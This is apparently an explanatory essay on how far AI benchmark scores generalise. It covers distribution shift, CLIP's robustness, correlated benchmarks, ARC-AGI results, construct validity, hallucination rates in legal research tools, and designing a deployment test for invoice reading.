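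The kind of unevenness may matter more than the amount. Coey worries that AI may be jagged "in an alien way which our institutions are not built to handle". Employers and licensing bodies test a small part of a job and assume that anybody who passes can also do the neighbouring parts. Mitchell argues in a later Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, that this assumption fails for AI, where one skill doesn't predict similar ones as it often does in people. That claim is too general, since benchmark scores do correlate across models, but examiners still have to test a model on some of the neighbouring parts of a job to know whether it can do them.

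### Will the unevenness last?

Many people expect AI's weak spots to disappear as models improve. One argument is that once AI systems can do AI research, they can work on whatever they are still bad at. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, accepts that this might happen but gives four reasons to expect large differences between tasks for some time:

- Developers can train a model intensively when a computer can check its answers, as with mathematics and code. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good.
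- A codebase is text that a developer can paste into a model. A university finance officer relies on awkward websites, outdated guidance and knowing whom to call for an exception.
- A scientist's AI assistant rarely meets anyone who wants it to fail. A customer-service agent or a military system does.
- Some work is physical, and even work that people can do by video call may depend on experience with equipment or on relationships built up over years.

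Toner doesn't conclude from this that progress will be slow, or that AI can't eventually do all of these things better than people. The point about context fits the tests of whole jobs, where even leading agents did poorly when they had to search thousands of files. Some of the reasons are more permanent than others. Better access to an organisation's records might solve much of the finance officer's problem without any change in the model, but nobody can shorten the years it takes to judge a strategy.

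Morris and colleagues also expect jaggedness to last, though they acknowledge that it could be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system might remove its own weaknesses. There is little evidence on whether jaggedness is currently increasing or decreasing. Coey says that the gap between the best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps improving while every model still makes some basic mistakes, but offers no measurements. The Gemini example suggests that the gap is shrinking, but it covers only two tasks.

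The narrow-task illusion may fade even if models' abilities stay uneven. A gap between mental and physical work misleads few people, because nobody is likely to trust a chatbot to repair a boiler just because it writes good code. Gaps between tasks that look alike are more misleading. Toner shows that models of 2024 could answer about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Users can learn about such gaps from experience, but each new model may have different ones. Somebody who stopped showing pictures to chatbots in 2024 may be avoiding tasks that a newer model can do.

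## When does narrow success carry over to broader tasks?

People choosing between two models usually have to rely on tests that don't match their own work. They can still often pick the better one, because a model that scores higher on one test tends to score higher on others. For example, classifiers scored lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, but their ranking stayed much the same.

### Accuracy on the line

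In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how widely this holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each one on data from the same source as its training data and on data from a different source. They then plotted the two scores against each other, with one point per model.

For many pairs of tests, the points fall close to a straight line once each accuracy is converted to a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 98% becomes 2). An R² of 1 means every point lies exactly on the line.

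| Familiar test | New test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories | CINIC-10, the same categories from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

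Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same source, usually moved it along the line and not off it. The line also lies below equal performance, so nearly every model loses something on the new test. In a simplified mathematical version of the problem, Miller and colleagues derived the relation

z(new) ≈ k · z(old)

where z is the position on the bell curve and k depends on the shift. With k = 0.7, the value in their simulation, a model with 90% on the old test gets about 82% on the new one, and a model with 99% gets about 95%. The second model makes five times as many errors as its old score suggests, but it is still much the better choice.

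The derivation also suggests when the line should break down. It treats the two categories as clouds of points and the shift as a move in a random direction. When the points have many dimensions, a random shift rarely aligns with the particular features that a classifier uses, so it harms all classifiers to a similar degree. But somebody who studies the classifier first can choose a shift that does align with those features. KataGo's opponents did something similar when they searched for positions that it handled badly.

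Even without an adversary, an ordinary-looking change in the data can make a model's old score much less useful for predicting its new one. Models with 95% accuracy on breast tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. When random noise was added to small photographs, the linear fit between accuracy on the original and noisy versions had an R² of only 0.44. The R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs.

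On some data, models that score higher on the familiar test tend to score lower on the new one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several real examples in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, and point out that researchers who keep only the models with the best familiar scores will miss this pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced the reversal by training models on data with a shortcut and many wrong labels. The reversal disappeared when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

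A tester can look for warning signs without labelling any new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracy on new data is linearly related to their accuracy on the original data, the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer on the two datasets are also linearly related. When accuracy doesn't show this pattern, neither does agreement. Checking agreement requires only the models' answers, but the rule is empirical and may have exceptions.

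### What broad training data changed

If nearly all models lie on one line, a model does better on new data by scoring higher on the old test. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, was an important exception to this pattern. It learned by matching 400 million web images with their text. To classify images, a tester writes a short description of each category and CLIP picks the one that best matches the image, so it needs no ImageNet training examples.

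Researchers describe a model like this by its effective robustness, which is its height above the line:

ρ(f) = A_new(f) − β(A_old(f))

Here A is accuracy, and β gives the new score predicted by the line for ImageNet-trained models. Ordinary ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about 6. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found that CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on new images by up to 75% over seven test sets of naturally varied images.

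Further training on ImageNet removed most of this advantage. It raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, a gain equal to several years of progress on that benchmark. But CLIP's average accuracy on the seven other sets fell slightly, which a developer who tracked only the ImageNet score would have missed.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness and traced it to the diversity of the training images. In one experiment, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the pictures with that text and another on the same pictures with the usual labels. The model trained with text was no more robust. Earlier work had already shown that training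 on more data from the same source doesn't make a model more accurate on shifted data than its accuracy on the standard test set would predict.

Diverse training images could help a model either by teaching it to handle unfamiliar kinds of picture or by leaving fewer kinds unfamiliar. To separate these effects, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed drawings, paintings and similar renditions from the training data. They trained each model below on 57 million images and also removed misplaced photographs and drawings from the test sets.

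| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP recognised fewer than half as many drawings when its training data contained none. Some of its ability still carried over, mostly to inputs fairly close to the training data. The model trained only on photographs kept all of CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs, and models that had seen more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' conclusion that web-scale training merely creates an illusion of generalisation is therefore a little too strong.

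Whether a model generalises to drawings or has seen millions of them doesn't matter to someone who wants to sort drawings, but it does matter for inputs that are rare on the web. CLIP correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, fewer than a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels. Its training data contained almost nothing like these digits. Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, call it naive to assume that a large enough data set will cover everything. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally gained robustness only on naturally occurring shifts.

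### One main factor in benchmark scores

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how the same models ranked on pairs of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's result in mathematics therefore helps predict its rank in coding.

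However, the correlations depend on which models are in the sample. Among children aged five to fifteen, arithmetic and spelling scores would correlate very strongly, mostly because older children do better at both. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about benchmark results spread over several years, since newer models beat much older ones at almost everything. A buyer comparing models released in the same month should expect a weaker correlation.

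Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also looked for the smallest number of underlying scales that would account for the scores. It found one large common component and a second of borderline significance. The second, called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, is associated with good results on agentic tasks and poor results on vision and perhaps mathematics. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and concluded that the usual ways of reporting scores understate how strongly benchmarks are related.

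Other researchers have found one factor or three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models tested and to benchmark collections that are too narrow. It seems fairly certain that a large common factor exists, but it's less clear how many smaller ones there are.

Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities somebody has. A common factor therefore doesn't show that a model can do everything. The following invented scores show why that matters. A company tests four models on typed forms, then on scanned invoices, 10% of which are upside down.

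| Model | Typed forms | All invoices | Invoices the right way up | Upside-down invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 55% | 60% | 10% |
| B | 71% | 64% | 70% | 10% |
| C | 82% | 72% | 80% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 81% | 90% | 0% |

The correlation between scores on typed forms and scores on all invoices is 0.997, and D scores highest on both. D nevertheless fails on every upside-down invoice. The correlation doesn't show this because it depends only on how the models compare with each other, and would be the same if every model's invoice score were 30 points lower. Upside-down invoices are also too small a share of the total to change the ranking. The typed-form test is therefore good evidence about which model to buy, but almost no evidence about whether to let that model process invoices unchecked.

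### Do commonsense benchmarks predict other tasks?

If all benchmarks share a common factor, a test labeled "commonsense" might predict performance on other tasks merely because strong models do well on everything. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tried to find out whether such tests add any predictive power beyond general capability. They ran 23 open models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, revised versions of those four, and eight other tasks that call for similar reasoning, such as predicting what a character with a false belief will do. They measured general capability with tests of grammar, mathematics and science.

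The commonsense benchmarks correlated clearly with the false-belief task and with TRIP, which asks whether a sequence of physical events is possible. For most of the other tasks, the correlation was weak or inconsistent, and for two it was sometimes negative. A model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on another task by six places on average. Randomly ordering the 23 models would give an expected difference of 7.7, so the benchmarks predicted a model's exact rank not much better than chance.

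Gevers and Daelemans then removed the part of each score that a model's size, family and general capability could predict, and correlated what was left. None of the correlations remained statistically significant, but with so few models and so many controls, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The commonsense scores did help predict the other results in a second test, which fitted a prediction on five model families and applied it to the sixth. Adding the scores raised R² from about −0.28 to 0.48 for false beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP. A negative R² means that the prediction was worse than guessing the average every time.

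A benchmark's name was a poor guide to which tasks it would predict. Social reasoning benchmarks were more closely related to social tasks than to other tasks, but they had no clear advantage over other commonsense benchmarks in predicting social tasks. Across all areas, benchmarks were less closely related to tasks in their own area than to tasks in other areas. The revised versions, which fix known faults, predicted no better than the originals. Some of the weak results may be due to small tests. One task had only 31 questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which would make even a strong relationship look weaker.

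Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, are more sceptical about tests of "intelligence". They compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their scores on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and on practical tasks such as answering questions. Models with higher puzzle scores weren't necessarily better on the other two.

This is weaker evidence against a common factor than it looks. Most models in 2025 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2, which limits how strongly those scores can correlate with any others. LMArena voters may also be rewarding style. Epoch's result and this one can both be right, because many pairs can be weakly correlated even when the median correlation is 0.68. The paper's recommendation to measure average performance over a varied set of tasks doesn't depend on the plots.

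### Gaps that closed

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are easy for people and should be hard to prepare a model for. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026, so the low early score did not mean that such puzzles would stay out of reach.

The next version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, reports that people can solve all of them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 69% on ARC-AGI-2. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the same model had the best score, at 0.5%, so success on the grids had barely carried over to the games. This gap also narrowed, and faster than the earlier one. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July,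 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness.

On the same day, the foundation also ran Astra in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the record of earlier moves that a model works from, and it scored 99.9%. The model was the same, so the extra 37 points came from the harness rather than from progress over time. Most of Astra's failures in the standard harness were therefore avoidable, and probably had more to do with handling a long record of moves than with working out the rules. The foundation uses the 62.7% from the standard harness to compare Astra with other models, which is sensible because those models didn't have software tailored to them. A customer can expect something like 99.9% only if the product they use has the same features.

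We can't tell from these numbers whether the models became better at unfamiliar problems or whether developers trained them on problems like these. Keeping the test puzzles private stops a model from memorising them, but a developer can still generate any number of similar ones to train on. As Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, testers can't measure how well training transfers to something new unless they know what the training contained, which AI companies don't disclose.

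Some evidence could still help to tell the explanations apart:

- Scores on other tests. Epoch AI publishes curves that give the expected score on each benchmark for a model of a given overall capability. If a model is far above the curve on ARC-AGI and ordinary elsewhere, targeted training is a likely explanation.
- A new test of the same ability, run before developers have had time to practise. The 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 was a result of this kind, and it counts against the idea that solving the grids had required a very general skill.
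- A controlled experiment. A developer could train two copies of a model, leave all ARC-like puzzles out of one, and compare them, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings.
- Learning something that the model can't have seen. Narayanan suggests a new language taught from a phrasebook, and both speakers would want to see real fluency before drawing a conclusion.

The answer is probably a mixture. Targeted training is legitimate, and it can produce a system that handles a wider range of inputs, as the changes that made StyleGAN-XL work on ImageNet did. The new score becomes misleading when someone treats it as evidence about tasks the training didn't cover.

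### One odd failure

Brooks warned against inferring broad competence from good performance, but people also make the opposite mistake and treat a single strange failure as proof that a model can't do something. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone warns that a system may have the relevant ability but be unable to show it under the conditions of the test. He therefore argues for comparisons that give people and machines similar constraints and the same task.

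One of his examples is a picture that looks like meaningless patterns to a person but that a classifier confidently labels as an object. The classifier had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person is free to say that the picture shows nothing, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier's vision is nothing like ours. People did much better than chance when Zhou and Firestone asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen.

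A low score on a narrow task can also understate broader ability, as a comparison in the CLIP paper shows. Five people sorted 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds without seeing any examples and averaged 54%, while CLIP scored 93.5%. The people could tell dogs apart but didn't know the names of the breeds, and seeing one sample photograph of each breed raised their average to 76%.

Better prompts have reduced many language model failures. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to simple arithmetic problems, and a version of GPT-3 went from 17.7% to 78.7% correct. Someone who saw only the first score could reasonably have thought that the model couldn't do arithmetic. Tools can have a similar effect. Models that failed to list the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle wrote a program that printed them.

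Narayanan's favourite test of this sort is to play rock-paper-scissors with each new model in a chat window. He lets the model go first and wins every time. When he asked why he was so good, one model's answer was that he must be reading its mind. He takes this as a sign that the model hadn't learned the difference between simultaneous moves and taking turns. The game can show little more than that, and it gives very little evidence about whether the model can, for example, write a contract.

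How much a published failure shows about a model also depends on how hard someone looked for it. If a user tries 1,000 questions and posts the only wrong answer, the model's success rate on those questions was 99.9%. The posted answer disproves the claim that the model never fails, but it can't show that the model usually fails.

A failure is better evidence of a missing ability if it persists after rewording, extra time and suitable tools. KataGo still had trouble with rings after three attempts to fix it. A tester also has to check that the help doesn't supply the missing ability. "Think step by step" contains no information about the problem, so a model that then answers correctly has solved it without being given any of the solution. But telling a model to ignore the five small kiwis gives it the part of the solution it got wrong. The fair test is then a new problem with a different irrelevant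 remark and no hint.

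## What does a test score allow one to claim?

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle about emeralds that applies to any test score. Every emerald examined so far is green, so we expect the next one to be green too. Goodman invented a rival word, "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. But if the emeralds first examined in 2030 are grue, they will be blue.

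Examining more emeralds before 2030 doesn't help, because each green one is both "green" and "grue". Goodman's answer was that "green", unlike "grue", has a long history of successful predictions.

Reynolds (2026) applies the puzzle to benchmarks in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of a set of legal questions, each of which comes with the texts needed to answer it. This result fits both "it is good at legal reasoning" and "it is good at answering legal questions when somebody supplies the texts". The two descriptions lead to different predictions when a lawyer asks for a memo on the current law, because the model then has to find the relevant cases itself. The commission that examined Clever Hans also had evidence that fit more than one description of the ability being tested.

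Unlike grue, the narrower description of the model is quite plausible. Goodman's answer also helps less here, because the good record of predictions based on "legal reasoning" comes from people, who can usually learn to look up a statute if they can apply one.

More questions of the same kind can't settle the matter, as Bayes' rule makes clear:

new odds = old odds × P(result | broad description) / P(result | narrow description)

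Both descriptions predict 90% on questions with supplied texts, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same whether the tester asks 100 such questions or 100,000. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the broad description predicts success on 90% of memos and the narrow one on 30%. Each good memo then triples the odds in favour of the broad description, and each bad one divides them by seven. Four good memos in a row multiply the odds by 81. In the taxi study, researchers could compare the model with an existing map, but there is no such map of legal work, so a tester has to look for cases where the two descriptions predict different results.

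### Validity belongs to a claim

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation or use of the scores, while some theorists treat it as a property of the test itself. Anyone who proposes an interpretation or use should set out the steps from the test answers to the conclusion and give evidence for each step, with more evidence for more ambitious conclusions.

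In Kane's view, validity applies to the claims based on the typed-form test in the earlier example, rather than to the test itself. The 97% score is good evidence that the program can read typed forms, but poor evidence that it can read an office's mixed post.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider GSM8K a generally valid benchmark of performance on school mathematics, but want a clearer account of how its results relate to logical reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with logic. One of their suggestions is to let a model answer with a formula and have the scoring software calculate the result, so that arithmetic mistakes don't affect the score.

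### Benchmarks with ambitious names

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticises benchmarks that people present as measures of general ability. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He finds a room for carrots, another for things that can tickle you, and a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outdoors.

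One of their examples is ImageNet, which one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. In the 2011 version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Another is GLUE, a benchmark of "general language understanding". Its creators collected 30 proposals from colleagues and narrowed them to eight or nine tasks, partly for practical reasons such as licensing. All the tasks were in English and used single sentences or pairs of sentences. GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, had a somewhat wider range of tasks, and in 2021 Microsoft called an above-human score on it "an important milestone toward general AI".

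Raji and colleagues conclude that no data set can measure general ability, and that adding tasks is as futile as adding rooms to a museum meant to hold everything. The comparison is a little unfair, because a sample doesn't have to contain everything. A pollster can learn a lot about a country from a thousand well-chosen people. But the pollster knows which population those people came from, and nobody has a list of all language tasks to sample from. The criticism is therefore right about claims with no stated limits, but weaker against a benchmark for a defined kind of work, which is the kind they recommend building.

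Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark developers support their claims. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. Screening with GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

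| What the article does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Uses error margins or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Only about 41% of the articles gave a widely accepted definition of what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions given were contested. At least 27% of the articles chose some or all of their test items because the items were easy to obtain.

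These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two experts reading the same article averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, including several of the tests of whole jobs. It mostly recorded what authors wrote. A benchmark can work well even if nobody has defended it in print, but its users have to find the evidence themselves.

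### Two sound results that don't combine

Using a score usually takes more than one inference. A developer reports that a model does well on legal questions. Another company builds a research product on the model, and a law firm has its lawyers review the product's drafts. The firm wants to know whether the final memos will be reliable. Each stage may have a good study behind it, but Reynolds points out that good studies of the stages don't automatically support a conclusion about the whole chain:

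Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are inferences, and Warr(C) means that the evidence for C is good enough for the intended use. C₂ ∘ C₁ means drawing C₁ and then C₂. The crossed-out arrow means that good enough evidence for each inference doesn't guarantee good enough evidence for the combination.

Reynolds gives an invented example in which a model correctly answers 90% of questions about text supplied to it. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in a product's drafts. Both results are true, but 20% of the drafts also miss a case that decides the matter, and the lawyers aren't told to search for missing cases. One final memo in five is therefore defective. Neither result measures these omissions, because the benchmark involves no searching and the lawyers' study counts only fabricated citations.

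To find such gaps, Reynolds compares five things wherever a study's result is used in the next inference. The table shows this comparison for the law firm.

| | Benchmark | Product | Reviewed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | The model with a legal database, search settings and instructions | The product and the lawyers who check it |
| Population | Questions written to the benchmark's rules | The firm's research requests | The same requests |
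| Conditions | Relevant texts supplied | The product searches the firm's database | Lawyers follow written review instructions |
| Outcome | Answer matches the reference answer | Defects in the draft | Defects left in the final memo |
| Period | Date of the test | Model version and database at the time of the trial | The next six months |

All five change between the benchmark and the product. The benchmark is still relevant, but someone needs evidence of how each change affects the results, and the fact that the product contains the model doesn't provide it. The firm can keep the population the same between the product and the reviewed work by scoring each memo before and after review. It still has to measure how well the review works, and to test again if the model or database changes during the six months.

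Results can also fail to combine when all five match. Reynolds describes such a case, illustrated here with invented numbers. Two systems each draft 100 memos for the same requests, and the same lawyers review them. System A has the higher benchmark score.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 40 |
| Defective drafts the lawyers catch and fix | 5 | 40 |
| Defective final memos | 5 | 0 |
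| Defective final memos predicted from the average catch rate | 1 | 4 |

The lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. If the firm applies that rate to both systems, it will expect A to produce the better final memos, when in fact B does. A mostly leaves out relevant cases, which are hard to notice because they aren't there. B mostly invents citations, and the lawyers discover this when they look them up. If review introduces no new defects, the correct calculation is

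P(final defect | system) = P(draft defect | system) × P(lawyers miss it | draft defect, system)

The average catch rate leaves out "system" in the last term. A reader can correct the mistake with separate catch rates for A and B, but not with the 90% alone.

Reynolds acknowledges that Kane's approach can already include all of these assumptions. The five comparisons are mainly a checklist for evidence from several organisations, none of which sees the whole chain. Nobody has yet tested whether evaluators who use the checklist make better decisions.

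### Legal research tools "free of hallucination"

In 2023 and 2024, the legal publisher LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, another legal publisher, said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Their products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The companies inferred from the quality of the documents that the answers would be reliable, but published no measurements to support this.

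In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these products with 202 questions about US law. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick ones that produced errors. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no sources for its main points.

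| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Even the two products with the lowest rates hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low partly because it gave so few complete answers. Nearly half of those answers were hallucinated.

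The LexisNexis claim is arguably true in a narrow sense, since the links lead to real documents. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI returned a real Virginia case. But Wilgarten is fictional, and another judge wrote the opinion. A lawyer has to read the source to find this kind of error, so it can be harder to spot than an invented case.

The search did seem to help, because all three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without a database. But a law firm's rate could be higher or lower than the measured ones, because Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected the questions instead of sampling them from lawyers' work. Grading also required judgement, and when another grader checked 48 answers, the two gradings agreed on 85%. The products tested are from 2024, and the results can't show how well the new version that LexisNexis released soon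 after the test works.

### Would this rule out every claim?

One might object that these are just the usual problems of induction, since every prediction goes beyond the cases it rests on. If a tester had to rule out every possible difference between past and future cases, no test would justify using anything.

Reynolds asks testers to check only differences that could plausibly change the result, judging by earlier failures and knowledge of the work. For example, a request arriving on a different day of the week doesn't require a new test, but a new search index does, because the product's answers depend on what the search finds.

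A hypothetical trial in the same paper shows that a test score can still support some claims. A Canadian law firm will accept a product if fewer than 3% of the reviewed memos are defective and none contains a citation that leads nowhere. It tries the product on 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee should get. After review, one termination memo is defective. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably below 2.4%, so the firm can use the product for such requests. Of the notice memos, 18 are defective and two have citations that lead nowhere, so the firm shouldn't use it for those. The trial doesn't show how the product would perform with a later model or database.

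The firm can decide all this without knowing whether the model is good at legal reasoning. Because the firm tested only one product, the trial also doesn't show that the benchmark predicted the result. Testing that would require running several systems on the same requests and checking whether those with higher benchmark scores produced fewer defects, much as Miller and colleagues compared image classifiers on two tests.

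The objection is right that judgement is still needed. No procedure can guarantee that a tester will think of every difference that matters. A developer can also rescue a failed claim by narrowing it afterwards to the cases that went well, though writing the claim down before the test makes this harder.

### Would a broader set of tests solve the problem?

Another reply is to test a model on many subjects, such as law, mathematics and programming. If it does well on all of them, a narrow explanation for its scores seems less likely.

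A test that covers many subjects rules out some narrow explanations, such as that the model knows only law. But if every question is short and supplies all the information needed, the test can't rule out that the model can handle only questions of that kind. Breadth helps most when it adds tasks on which the competing explanations predict different results. The law firm would learn more from ten tasks that require a search than from ten new school subjects.

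The parts of a battery may also overlap more than their names suggest. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how 48 of these ranked the models, leaving out eight whose scores were too close together or too sensitive to formatting. Two reasoning benchmarks often agreed no more with each other than with a knowledge benchmark, although they should agree more if reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities. A shared answer and scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

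Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their developers intended. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias tests. A better BBQ score may therefore partly reflect better reasoning, yet companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

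The common factor behind most benchmark scores could explain much of the overlap, but Desai and colleagues didn't separate its effect from the rest. Such a factor would partly support generalising from a battery of tests, though the pattern can change as new models appear. Reynolds cites Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which one common component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024. The figure fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived.

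An overall score also lets strong results make up for weak ones. That is fine if the score is only meant to describe average performance, but a model that scores highly in mathematics may still cite nonexistent cases in legal work. Averages can also hide changes in the scores on individual questions. In data that Reynolds takes from Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, adding irrelevant text to benchmark questions typically changed a model's average score by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. A stable average therefore doesn't justify the claim that irrelevant text has no effect on the answers.

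### One claim, rewritten

The advertisement for Lexis+ AI promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The results support this claim instead:

In March and April 2024, Lexis+ AI answered 202 US law questions that university researchers had written or collected. Without correction by a lawyer, 65% of its answers were accurate and cited suitable sources, 18% were incomplete, and 17% contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the answer.

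The rewritten claim states the object, population, conditions, outcome and period, so readers can compare each with their own situation. A firm that uses a newer version of the product, or asks mostly routine questions, would need more evidence before expecting the same rates. Even so, the claim would have given a lawyer in 2024 good reason to read the cited cases before relying on an answer.

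## How should a system be tested over the inputs it will meet?

Suppose a company wants a program to read its invoices and enter the supplier, date and total in its accounts. In the vendor's test, the program read 98% of typed invoices correctly. But the company also receives scans, handwritten invoices and a few kinds of document that nobody has looked at closely. To find out how the program will do on all of them, the company needs to run its own test, following the steps below in roughly that order. The invoice figures are invented.

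### State the intended range of inputs

Makers of self-driving cars call the conditions a car is built to handle its operational design domain. These can include road type, speed, weather and time of day. A car built for dry motorways in daylight has to hand over control or stop safely if it starts to snow.

The company can describe its invoices in the same way, for example as documents of up to ten pages, in English or German, with amounts in euros. Before the test, it has to write down this description and what happens to any other document, such as passing it to a clerk.

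A car can often use a map to check whether it is on a motorway, but the invoice software has to detect from the page itself that a document is outside its range, and it will sometimes be wrong. The tester should therefore mix in some excluded documents and count how many reach the reader anyway.

### Sample from real use

Next, the company draws invoices at random from those that arrived in recent months. If staff pick "typical" ones, they will probably leave out the coffee-stained receipt. A clerk records the correct entries before seeing the reader's output, so that its plausible mistakes don't influence the clerk's answers.

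| Kind of invoice | Share of intake | Correct | Points added to overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 60% | 98% | 58.80 |
| Scanned | 25% | 85% | 21.25 |
| Handwritten | 10% | 60% | 6.00 |
| Kinds never sampled | 5% | unknown | 0 to 5 |
| All | 100% | | 86.05 to 91.05 |

The last kind might include phone photographs, which go to a separate mailbox that the first sample missed.

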